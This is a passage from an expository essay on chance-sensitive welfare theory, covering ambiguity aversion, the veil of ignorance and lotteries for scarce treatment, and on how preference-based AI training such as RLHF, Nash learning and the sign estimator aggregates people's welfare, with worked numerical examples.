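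She is equally likely to win with either coin, so she can prefer the fair one only if winning or losing is better after a real chance. Under the formula, if winning is worth 10 with both coins, losing must be worth 4.14 with the fair coin and 0 with the trick coin.

The theory covers the Allais paradox in a similar way. Many people would choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $4 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would choose a 10% chance of $4 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose getting nothing is worth 0 and getting $1 million is worth 10. Under expected utility theory, the first choice implies $4 million is worth less than 11, while the second implies it is worth more.

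If chances matter, $4 million can be worth 12 in both choices. Ending up with nothing may be much worse after a 99% chance of becoming a millionaire than after a 10% chance. If ending up with nothing after the 99% chance is worth −20, the first gamble is worth 0.89 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.9, slightly less than the certain million, which is worth 10. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $4 million is still worth more than the alternative, 1.2 compared with 1.1.

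Having had a chance makes losing better in the coin case but worse in the Allais case. Stefánsson fits both patterns with a curve that flattens as the chance rises, then steepens just before certainty. The square root only flattens, so it explains the coin case but not the Allais choices.

### Stefánsson's function behind the veil

Stefánsson puts an observer with these attitudes behind the veil of ignorance. He keeps Buchak's premise that we should choose cautiously for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, and argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of caution. The trick coin offers the same expected chance of winning as the fair one, but its possible chances vary more, much as the possible returns on a risky investment do.

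Let D be a distribution of welfare over groups of people, with αᵢ as the observer's chance of belonging to group i. By Jeffrey's rule, the value of D is an average over the ways it could turn out for her, and each way consists in belonging to one of the groups. By the Principal Principle, her probability of belonging to group i is αᵢ. Therefore

W(D) = Σᵢ αᵢ × u(belonging to group i, given D).

Stefánsson calls this *Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism*. In his example, half the people are in a group with a utility of 9 and half are in a group with a utility of 4. These numbers measure how well each group lives, apart from any concern about how others fare. Given the unequal distribution, the utilities of belonging to the groups are 3 and 2. Stefánsson interprets these as the moral value of someone being in each group. The distribution's score is then ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

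Under chance neutrality, the distribution does not affect the value of belonging to a group. The utilities stay at 9 and 4, so the score is their average, 6.5, and the function is average utilitarianism.

A weaker assumption, *generalised chance neutrality*, allows the value of belonging to a group to differ from the group's utility, but only through a fixed function π that is the same for every distribution:

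W(D) = Σᵢ αᵢ × π(uᵢ).

This formula gives average utilitarianism if π is a straight line and prioritarianism if π flattens as welfare rises. Stefánsson's numbers fit it too, since 3 and 2 are the square roots of 9 and 4. His view differs from prioritarianism only when we compare distributions. If everyone belonged to the better-off group, a prioritarian using the square root would still count each person as 3, but Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism could count each as 5 because nobody is worse off.

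In this setting, prioritarianism also implies that being certain of something can differ in value from the thing itself. If everyone has a utility of 9, the observer is certain to have a life worth 9, but taking the square root gives that certainty a value of 3. Stefánsson suspects that many prioritarians will find this hard to accept.

An ambiguity-averse observer can accept neither average utilitarianism nor prioritarianism. Under either kind of chance neutrality, the values of winning and losing don't depend on which coin she uses. She is 50% confident of winning with either coin, so the two bets must be equally good. To prefer the fair coin, she has to let the value of an outcome depend on its chance.

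That part of the argument is sound, but the step from ambiguity aversion to equality is weaker. Stefánsson claims that an ambiguity-averse observer values a place in the better-off group more when everyone belongs to it. But suppose she values a society where everyone has 9 at 9, and one where everyone has 4 at 4. If she will get one of these but doesn't know which, her prospect is worth 6.5, like a bet on the trick coin. If she is ambiguity-averse, she must value a society with half the people at 9 and half at 4 at more than 6.5, and so choose it over one where everyone has 6.5. An observer who values the half-and-half society at 2.5, as in the example, would prefer the trick coin.

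Ambiguity aversion therefore gives the observer a reason to depart from the average, but in favour of the unequal distribution. A dislike of inequality has to come from something else, such as the steep part of the curve near certainty, where even a small risk of being badly off greatly lowers the observer's valuation.

### Lottery and Fixed behind the veil

Fixed gives Ann the good treatment, so an observer with a known 50% chance of being Ann has a known 50% chance of getting it. Lottery gives her the same known chance, so the two options are equally good, at 7.07 with the square root. Stefánsson's function works this way if the observer's chance of belonging to a group equals the group's share of the population. In that case, the veil can't explain why Diamond preferred the toss.

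But one could say instead that the observer already is Ann or Bob and doesn't know which, since nobody draws her at random from the population. Fixed is then like the trick coin, because she is either certain to be treated or certain not to be, and it is worth 5. Lottery gives her a real 50% chance of treatment whoever she is, so it is worth 7.07. Stefánsson describes a similar pair of gambles. One gives a person a 50% chance of an excellent life and a 50% chance of a life barely worth living. The other guarantees one of these lives, but she doesn't know which. If she is ambiguity-averse, she prefers the first gamble.

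The comparison depends on what counts as a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson call any probability that should guide a person who knows it a chance, including some that rest only on evidence. If evidence is enough, the observer's 50% probability of being Ann could be a chance, and Fixed would tie with Lottery. But her 50% confidence in the trick coin might then be a chance too, and the coins would no longer differ. A narrower definition separates Lottery from Fixed, but the observer then has no known chance of being anyone.

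Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, replaces the single probability with the set of all possible probabilities to model complete ignorance. He applies this to a theorem by the economist Abba Lerner, in which a planner divides a fixed income without knowing who has which utility function. If every way of matching people to utility functions is equally likely, an equal split maximises expected welfare, given some further assumptions. With the full set of probabilities, the equal split remains acceptable under several decision rules, but some of those rules also allow very unjust distributions.

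The choice of rule matters just as much at the clinic, where the observer's ignorance about who she is favours Lottery only if her rule is cautious. Suppose she knows that the coin is fair but considers every probability of being Ann possible. If she judges each option by its lowest expected welfare, Lottery scores 5, Safe 4 and Fixed 0. If she judges by the highest, Fixed is best, with a score of 10.

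### When a planner prefers the lottery

A planner can value chances without using the veil. Bradley and Stefánsson ask which attitudes to risk and inequality lead her to prefer a lottery, and they compare two amounts:

- The *certainty equivalent*, c, is the amount that would be as good for a person, if she had it for certain, as her place in the lottery.
- The *equality equivalent*, e, is the amount that would be as good overall, if everyone had it, as giving the whole benefit to one person.

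Suppose Ann and Bob have the same certainty equivalent, c. The lottery is then as good as giving each of them c, by ex ante Pareto. The outright gift is as good as giving each of them e, by the definition of e. The planner therefore prefers the lottery exactly when e is less than c, that is, when she is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

For example, a planner who uses the ex ante square-root function at the clinic has an e of 2.5. Ann and Bob each have a c of 5, so she holds the lottery. When people's certainty equivalents differ, she holds the lottery if e is below all of them and rejects it if e is above all of them. If e is between them, her choice depends on how she combines people's interests.

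Now let a kidney be worth 1 to each of two patients, and let the planner add up the value of their prospects.

| Value of a chance p | Half chance for each patient | Lottery, total | Outright gift, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| p² (cautious) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| √p (chance-sensitive) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |

With p², the risk makes the lottery worse for the patients, and the planner chooses it only if her equality equivalent is below 0.25. Buchak's argument doesn't imply that it is. If the planner doesn't know the patients' attitudes to risk, she applies the same cautious function to risk and to inequality, so e and c are both 0.25 and she is indifferent. If she does know them, she uses those attitudes to value the patients' prospects, and she may or may not dislike inequality more than they dislike risk.

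Many psychologists describe people's choices with a function that overweights small chances and underweights larger ones, but this function is a strange basis for judging fairness. If a one-third chance is worth 0.35, a half chance 0.42 and certainty 1, the planner would hold a lottery among three patients, for a total of 1.05, but not between two, for a total of 0.84.

If people value a chance p of the good at √p of the good, the planner prefers the lottery even if she is indifferent to inequality. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that she prefers it whenever people value a 1/n chance at more than 1/n of the good and she does not favour inequality for its own sake. They think this best explains Diamond's judgment, because ambiguity aversion already gives us a reason to think people value chances this way.

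The experiments support the theory less than they seem to, because they show only that people value a known half chance more than an unknown one. The theory also values the trick coin at exactly half the prize, so the fair coin must be worth more than half. But someone could value the fair coin at half the prize or less, and the trick coin at less still. Under the theory, an ambiguity-averse Ann must prefer a coin toss for the good treatment to a certain welfare of 5, and with the square root even to a certain 7, but a dislike of unknown chances doesn't show that she would.

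### Better odds for those at greater risk

Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* argues for a narrower principle that doesn't rely on ambiguity aversion. Suppose Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has a two-thirds chance. They are alike in every other way that matters, and we can raise one person's chance by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. Stefánsson would help Ahmed, because Bogart is already more likely to survive and so has a weaker claim.

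The Pigou–Dalton principle in economics similarly favours giving a fixed increase in welfare to the worse-off person. Many ex post egalitarians and prioritarians accept it for welfare, but their functions rank helping Ahmed and helping Bogart equally. The sum of the square roots of the two people's chances is higher if Ahmed is helped (1.591 against 1.583), while the sum of the squares is higher if Bogart is helped. Stefánsson's principle also favours Lottery over Fixed when survival is at stake, because it ranks two chances of 50% above one of 100% and one of 0%.

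In his next case, a trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue, which would give him a 98% chance of never having a fatal accident at work. The same money could instead raise that chance from 98% to 98.98% for each of 100 other miners. Each option prevents 0.98 expected deaths. Stefánsson divides the rescue into 100 steps of 0.98 percentage points and compares each step with the improvement for one of the other miners. The trapped miner has the lower chance at every step, including the last, which raises his from 97.02% to 98%. Given a weak assumption about how to combine these comparisons, the rescue is better overall.

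A planner could use Stefánsson's principle just to break ties, but a full chance-sensitive function can lead to more deaths. With the square root, the rescue adds 0.99 and the safety measures add 0.49. The measures would have to protect more than 200 miners to score higher than the rescue, and at that number they would prevent almost two expected deaths. Just below it, the planner would still choose the rescue and accept about one additional expected death to give one man better odds.

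The principle also fits badly with the steep end of the curve that Stefánsson uses for the Allais choices, where raising a chance from 90% to 100% is worth more than raising it from 80% to 90%. He allows that the principle may have an exception when we can make the better-off person's survival certain.

### Impartiality under ambiguity

Under state dominance, the planner in Diamond's case cannot prefer a fair toss to an outright gift, or a fair coin to a trick coin. Suppose the clinic can use either coin, and Ann wins on heads and Bob on tails. If both patients dislike ambiguous odds, both prefer the fair coin. But however the coins land, each leaves one patient treated and the other untreated. An impartial planner considers these results equally good, so state dominance requires her to be indifferent between the coins, even though both patients prefer the fair one and neither coin is better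 for equality.

In *Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity*, Bradley uses a version of this case with balls drawn from urns. He assumes impartiality, state dominance and a weak form of ex ante Pareto, which applies when the two options' outcomes in each state differ only in who gets what, or when everyone is equally well off in every state. He proves that these conditions rule out sensitivity to ambiguity in judgments of what is good for individuals and of what is good overall. They also rule out the Allais pattern and require the planner to apply the same attitude to risk to everyone's prospects. They don't imply utilitarianism, because Fleurbaey's function satisfies them.

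An impartial planner therefore has to give up at least one of three things: attitudes to risk and ambiguity that expected utility theory forbids, state dominance, or respect for unanimous interests when equality is not at stake. Bradley reports that Rowe and Voorhoeve allow a planner to be sensitive both to ambiguity about the overall distribution and to the ambiguity each person faces. Bradley's result implies that an impartial planner who follows them must give up state dominance or the weak Pareto condition.

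Stefánsson gives up state dominance. In his example, a planner can give one person a coin toss between welfare of 30 and 70, and another a certain 50. One of them likes risk and the other dislikes it, and both are happier if the one who likes risk gets the toss. Reversing the assignment only swaps their welfare levels in each state, so impartiality and state dominance make the planner indifferent. Stefánsson compares this indifference to not caring whether two people each get the ice cream they like or the ice cream the other person likes.

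The example assumes that the numbers leave out how good or bad it is for someone to face a risk. If they included it, the bold person's toss and the cautious person's toss would have different outcomes, and state dominance would no longer make the planner indifferent. Bradley suggests that a defender of expected utility could treat chances as features of outcomes, and Broome treats fairness in much the same way. Stefánsson replies that the choice depends on what the model is for. He wants to ask how a planner should respond to risk, which is easier if the description of an outcome doesn't already contain the answer.

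### Whether the theory permits too much

Some critics consider ambiguity aversion irrational because it can lead people to refuse free information or to abandon their own plans. Others think it can be reasonable, as in Bradley's example of a doctor who chooses a treatment with a well-established success rate of 85% over a new one that succeeded in 88% of a much smaller number of cases. According to Stefánsson, Fleurbaey argues that ambiguity aversion may be acceptable in personal choices but not in social ones.

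In the chance-sensitive theory, an ambiguity-averse person still has definite probabilities and maximises an average, so she is less open to the charge of irrationality than someone who refuses to assign probabilities. But she must explain why a chance that came to nothing is worth so much. If we use the square root and winning a fair toss for the good treatment keeps its utility of 10, losing the toss has a utility of 4.14. An untreated patient who lost the toss would then be slightly better off than one who received the ordinary treatment, which has a utility of 4.

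A smaller value for chances would avoid this, but the theory doesn't specify how large the value should be. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that the theory may be too permissive without further constraints, which they leave for other work. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley defends one possible constraint. If two acts have the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one more likely to produce the preferred outcome. This rules out a curve that falls as the chance rises. But p² and √p both satisfy it, so the kidney lottery could still be worth either 0.5 or 1.41.

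The constraint also causes trouble if we apply it to the planner. If the kidney is worth 1.01 to Ann and 1 to Bob, giving it to Ann guarantees the better outcome, so the constraint requires the planner to do that. But the square-root sum is higher for a fair coin toss, at about 1.42 compared with 1.005. The planner could reply that the outcome is different when Ann wins the kidney in a fair toss than when she is simply given it, but then the constraint would hardly restrict choices between lotteries.

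People may also differ in how much they value chances. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that a planner who maximises total good may sometimes give bolder people better odds, even if everyone would benefit equally from the treatment. They add that the planner usually won't know people's attitudes well enough to do this, so an equal lottery is a sensible default. They also say that rewarding boldness would encourage people to become less cautious.

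Bolder people do not always get better odds, however. Suppose a chance p is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob. Ann values a half chance more than Bob does, but the lottery with the highest total value gives her 25% and Bob 75%. Its total is 1.25, against 1.21 for an equal lottery, because Ann gets most of the benefit of a half chance from the first 25%. The best lottery depends on who gains more from a further increase in their chance. In either case, patients with equal claims may get unequal chances. A planner who thinks the toss should be fair must also value equal chances for their own sake.

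### What a learning system would have to ask

To estimate a chance-sensitive function, a system would first need a welfare scale that doesn't depend on gambles. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether Ann values a half chance highly or just gains little from better treatment. Stefánsson describes a method that the mathematician Franz Alt published in 1936, in which people compare exchanges. Someone who has an orange and a Mercedes might say whether she would rather swap the orange for an apple or the Mercedes for a Volvo. If her answers meet certain consistency conditions, they determine a utility scale up to its unit and zero point. At the clinic, suppose five equally valuable improvements lead from no treatment to the good treatment, and the first two lead to the ordinary treatment. If no treatment is 0 and the good treatment is 10, the ordinary treatment has a utility of 4.

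The system could then ask which certain outcome is as good for Ann as a known half chance of the good treatment, and repeat the question for other chances. It would also have to ask whether she prefers a fair coin to a trick coin. If she values the known half chance at 4 but still prefers the fair coin, no chance-sensitive function of this kind fits her, because the theory assigns the trick coin a value of 5.

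The system's data would have to record how each result came about as well as the result itself, because the system would need to ask people whether going untreated is better after a fair coin toss than after no toss. With three possible outcomes, the value of each can depend on two separate chances. The system can't ask about every combination of chances, so its designer would have to assume a shape for the function.

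To find the equality equivalent, the system would have to ask people to judge outcomes for others, such as what level of welfare, if both patients had it, would be as good overall as treating only one. It would also need a way to compare Ann's scale with Bob's, which neither exchanges nor gambles provide.

Even complete answers might not settle the value of a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that people benefit from having a chance even if they don't care about it. If this is right, a system can learn that Bob doesn't care about the toss, but its designer must still decide whether he should have a chance.

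## The average hidden in preference training (2017–2026)

Harsanyi's theorem gives each person a fixed weight and assumes everyone agrees about the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how an AI system should serve several people, its *principals*, who disagree about what is likely to happen. They found that the weights have to change as the system learns whose predictions were right.

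### A bet over a cake

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, both get 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

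A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the plan. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives Alice everything if r is above ⅔, gives Bob everything if r is below ⅓, and cuts the cake in half if r is in between.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that, for two principals, a policy has this property exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that at every step it maximises

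w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂].

P₁ is the probability that the first principal assigned beforehand to what the system has since observed, and E₁ is an expectation based on that principal's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5, seeing a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and cutting it in half scores 10.

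The proof treats the starting weights as probabilities held by an imaginary agent. This agent thinks there is a probability w₁ that the world works as Alice believes and that only her utility counts, and a probability w₂ that the same is true of Bob. A Pareto-optimal policy is one that this agent would choose. As the agent observes the world, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards whoever predicted the observations better. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they predict equally well, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

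If Alice wins a second, independent bet at the same odds, her weight grows to 81 times Bob's. Bob accepted this in advance only because he expected to win. The robot's plan also has the same fault as the clinic's weather plan. It produces a total of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while cutting the cake in half would produce 40. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they note that the loser must be willing to keep to the agreement after the bet is settled. Pareto-optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights. If Alice starts with a weight of 0.96, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

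### What a pooled score adds up

Critch and Russell's robot has both utility functions, but preference training usually uses only comparisons, pooled without regard to who made them. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of welfare, and 30% prefer B by 5. Average welfare is then higher under B by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8.

Now let each person choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with welfare as the score. People in the majority pick A 73.1% of the time, and people in the minority pick it 0.7% of the time. Overall, A wins

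0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514,

or 51.4% of comparisons. The reward model therefore gives A the higher score, and training moves the policy towards A. It wouldn't help the minority to care more. They already choose B 99.3% of the time, so if they preferred it by 500 units instead of 5, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) consider more than two responses. They call anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*, such as who is judging. They prove that with hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

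The fitted scores rank responses by total wins, as a league table does, because at the best fit each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. If the prediction were too low, raising the response's score would improve the fit. If X won more often than Y overall but did not get a higher score, the model would predict that X does no better than Y against any opponent, and so has no more wins in total, which contradicts the data.

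Borda count can differ from average welfare even when majorities agree with the average. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, people always choose the response that is better for them:

| Response | Welfare | Average welfare | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

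X has the highest average, and it beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%. But Y ranks first because it beats Z by 90% to 10%. If the developer leaves Z out of the comparisons, X ranks first. The ranking of X and Y therefore depends on which other responses people saw, even though those responses don't change how good X and Y are for anyone.

The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. This is unlikely when one response matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, even though it would greatly help the low-income minority and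 only slightly bother everyone else.

No other way of processing the comparisons can solve this in general. Suppose half of a population gains 3 from B compared with A and the other half loses 1. In a second population, half gains 1 and half loses 3. If people always choose what is better for them, both populations split evenly between A and B, even though B is better by 1 on average in the first and worse by 1 in the second.

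### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread indicates that something missing from the data, such as who was judging, affects how people rate the response.

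The researchers tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless. The reward model's training data did not include which standard each rater had used. To stop the prompt from giving this away, the researchers had a language model relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard reward model did so 25% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared the average of each distribution, but only 13% when they compared the 1st percentile. The ten-score version was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, against 68% for the standard model.

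The method also detected when the data mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when every rater judged helpfulness, 77% when every rater judged harmlessness, and 53% for the mixed data.

The improvement came from judging each response by its low scores, which means something different when the hidden context is the person. A planner who uses the 1st percentile judges a response by how well it suits almost the least satisfied person, which is close to maximin. This might be a good rule, but the success against jailbreaks doesn't support it, because the low scores there reflected different standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than different people.

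Learning a distribution doesn't recover average welfare either. For A and B, the formula can give 51.4% only if A has the higher mean.

### How much welfare training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how serious this problem can be. It divides the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach by the average utility of the policy a training method produces. The method's *distortion* is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

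Their model puts utilities between 0 and 1. Each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number s that measures how sharply choices follow utility. If s is 5, someone who gets 1 from x and 0 from y picks x 99.3% of the time. The developer has unlimited data but only one comparison from each person. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a distortion below

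D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

The proof uses a population in which a small group cares a great deal about one response. Let s be 5. This special response gives 20% of people a utility of 1 and everyone else 0. Every other response gives those 20% a utility of 0 and the remaining 80% a utility of 0.1. The average utility is 0.20 for the special response and 0.08 for each of the others. But the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and the others tie with one another, so the data look as if everyone were indifferent. With many responses to choose from, a training method would find the special one only by luck.

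This happens because choice probabilities follow an S-shaped curve. Near a tie, a little extra utility makes people noticeably more likely to choose a response. People with strong preferences already choose their favourite almost every time, so extra utility hardly shows in the data. The 70% and 30% groups from before fit the same model if we divide their utilities by 5. With the less preferred answer worth 0 to each person, A averages 0.14 and B averages 0.30, so always giving B yields 2.1 times the average utility of always giving A.

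If nothing keeps the policy close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most D², but for large s it can reach at least about s, roughly twice the minimum.

| Sharpness s | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper bound for RLHF (D²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

If the policy can move only a limited distance from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. Suppose s is 10 and there are three responses. Almost everyone gets a utility of 1 from c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b, but two people in 10,000 get 1 from b and 0 from the others. If nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, the reward model scores b above a, because b's few supporters always choose it over c. If the starting model hardly ever produces c, the policy can't move far enough to use it, so it produces b rather than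 a, even though b's average utility is 0.0002 and a's is 0.1.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this problem by not fitting scores. The aim is a policy, possibly a mixture, that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted policy. If majorities of equal size prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of scores can represent those preferences, but a policy that gives each response a third of the time is unbeatable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That can't be true of every population, since people who all agree never produce a cycle.

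Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly D, with or without a limit on how far the policy can move. The Nash policy does at least as well as the welfare-maximising one in direct comparisons, so they need to allow for the S-shaped curve only once, rather than twice as in RLHF's bound. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, Nash learning picks X, the best response on average. But when the choice is just between A and B, it picks A, as RLHF does, because A wins 51.4% of the time.

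In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", in the words of the subtitle. They analyse a version that clips rewards, which limits how extreme the scores can be. They focus on the mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the starting model produces. This mismatch also makes the example with c so bad, but fixing it can't bring the distortion below D, because that limit applies to every method that has one comparison per person.

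These ratios also depend on where the utility scale's zero is set, which people's choices can't determine. If A and B both gave everyone 1 more unit on the original scale, their averages would be 1.7 and 2.5. Always choosing A would then fall short by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.1, although the loss per person would still be 0.8.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the problem as one of unequal weights. They represent each person's preferences as a list of numbers for how much that person values each feature of a response. If the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of these lists. A person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who choose confidently have less influence. For example, a choice someone makes 73% of the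 time has a variance of 0.20, and one they make 99.3% of the time has a variance below 0.01.

Their alternative changes only the loss function. The standard loss penalises a reward model more when it gave a recorded choice a lower probability. The sign estimator counts how often the model's top-scoring response differs from the recorded choice, regardless of the margin. Training needs a smooth approximation to this count because the count changes in jumps.

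Aouad and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct ranking of average utilities if people's utilities are symmetric around the average. Symmetry means that for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. These differences cancel, so one response beats another in more than half of their comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher.

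They tested the method on 200 simulated people, built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a list of weights for each simulated person and took the average of these lists as the truth. Standard RLHF's estimate was 63° from this average, and the sign estimator's was 41° from it. An unrelated direction would typically be about 90° away. The sign estimator ranked 8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. It also did better than a method that tracked who made each comparison and sorted people into groups.

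These people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it. But they rarely disagreed much. On average, two randomly chosen people differed by about 10 percentage points in their probability of preferring an answer.

The assumption fails badly for A and B. A's average lead is −0.8, with the majority 1.8 above that and the minority 4.2 below it. The sign estimator gives the higher rank to whichever answer wins more than half the time, so it also ranks A above B. It therefore corrects an error in fitting many comparisons at once, but it can't detect that a minority has much more at stake.

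### When a system seems to maximise welfare

A system can maximise expected reward without maximising expected welfare. The expectation is over the policy's possible responses, and the reward can rank those responses differently from average welfare. So when RLHF neglects a minority, adding up welfare is not necessarily at fault. In both the Pell Grant case and the case of A and B, a planner who added up welfare would side with the minority.

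A concern for distribution also cannot be inferred from a system's choices. Suppose that the less preferred answer is worth 0 to each person. A prioritarian who adds up square roots scores A at 0.70 and B at 0.67. Buchak's observer with r(p) = p² scores them at 0.49 and 0.45. Both would choose A, as RLHF does, but their reasons involve the distribution of welfare, which RLHF does not take into account.

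One remedy is to learn each person's preferences separately. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) represent people's utilities as weights on known features, as Aouad and colleagues do. The paper shows that a system maximises total welfare if it averages these weights over people and always chooses what the average favours. It cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify summing utilities. The system still needs to measure how strong people's preferences are, in units that are comparable between people.

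Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in the majority claimed to prefer A by 3 units instead of 1, A would win by 2.1 to 1.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine *strategyproof* rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule holds a separate vote on each question and counts only which answer people prefer. Another picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Both ignore how strongly people feel, so the first gives A and the second gives A 70% of the time. This loses welfare when people are honest, but protects them from one another's exaggerations. Borda count doesn't fully protect them, because people can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings.

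A system can also avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) that a chatbot with user accounts often has some information about who is asking. If it gives A to the 70% and B to the 30%, average welfare is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, compared with 1.5 if everyone gets B. Their method trains a single policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. It limits distortion to D within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The limit approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

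This works for coffee and for most advice, because one person's answer needn't affect anyone else. But at the clinic, Ann and Bob can't both have the free place, no matter how much the system knows about them.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to add up

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that even a system that combined everyone's preferences perfectly would have the wrong target. A preference for one answer over another leaves out the reasons for it, such as whether someone finds the answer kind, honest or merely flattering. A utility function also ranks everything on a single scale, which may be impossible to do with people's values. And expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't rule out cruel or self-destructive ones. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its social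 role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate these standards.

The way developers collect comparisons supports part of this criticism. The instructions that Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's told raters to reward honest and thoughtful attempts to help, like those of a friend or an expert. Raters who follow such instructions apply a standard of good assistance instead of reporting what would be best for themselves. The resulting score averages those judgments, and even a perfect method of averaging wouldn't make it a measure of the raters' welfare. Some recorded choices may not express a stable view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses annotators' inconsistency to test whether their recorded preferences are valid, and finds that inconsistency varies between subjects and affects the combined result.

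A defender of the sum can reply that preferences are only evidence of welfare. On Broome's reading, Harsanyi's theorem is about what is good for people, so a planner can disregard a preference that rests on a mistake. Harsanyi wanted to use the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, and to exclude hostile ones, such as those that come from sadism or envy. This reply answers the objection about bad preferences, but someone has to decide which preferences are mistaken or hostile, and comparisons alone can't show that. The reply doesn't answer the objection that some values can't be ranked on one scale, because Harsanyi's proof requires that any two options can be ranked by how good they are for each person.

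Another reply is that negotiation still requires weighing people against one another. If 70% of the negotiators slightly prefer one standard and 30% strongly prefer another, they need a way to choose between the two standards. Requiring everyone to agree gives each person a veto, which favours those who are content without an agreement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people often agree on a standard while disagreeing about what they want. Patients who disagree about whether a chatbot should state the odds of a bad diagnosis could all agree that it should ask first. But when Ann and Bob need the same treatment, the standard they negotiate must specify who gets it or how to decide.

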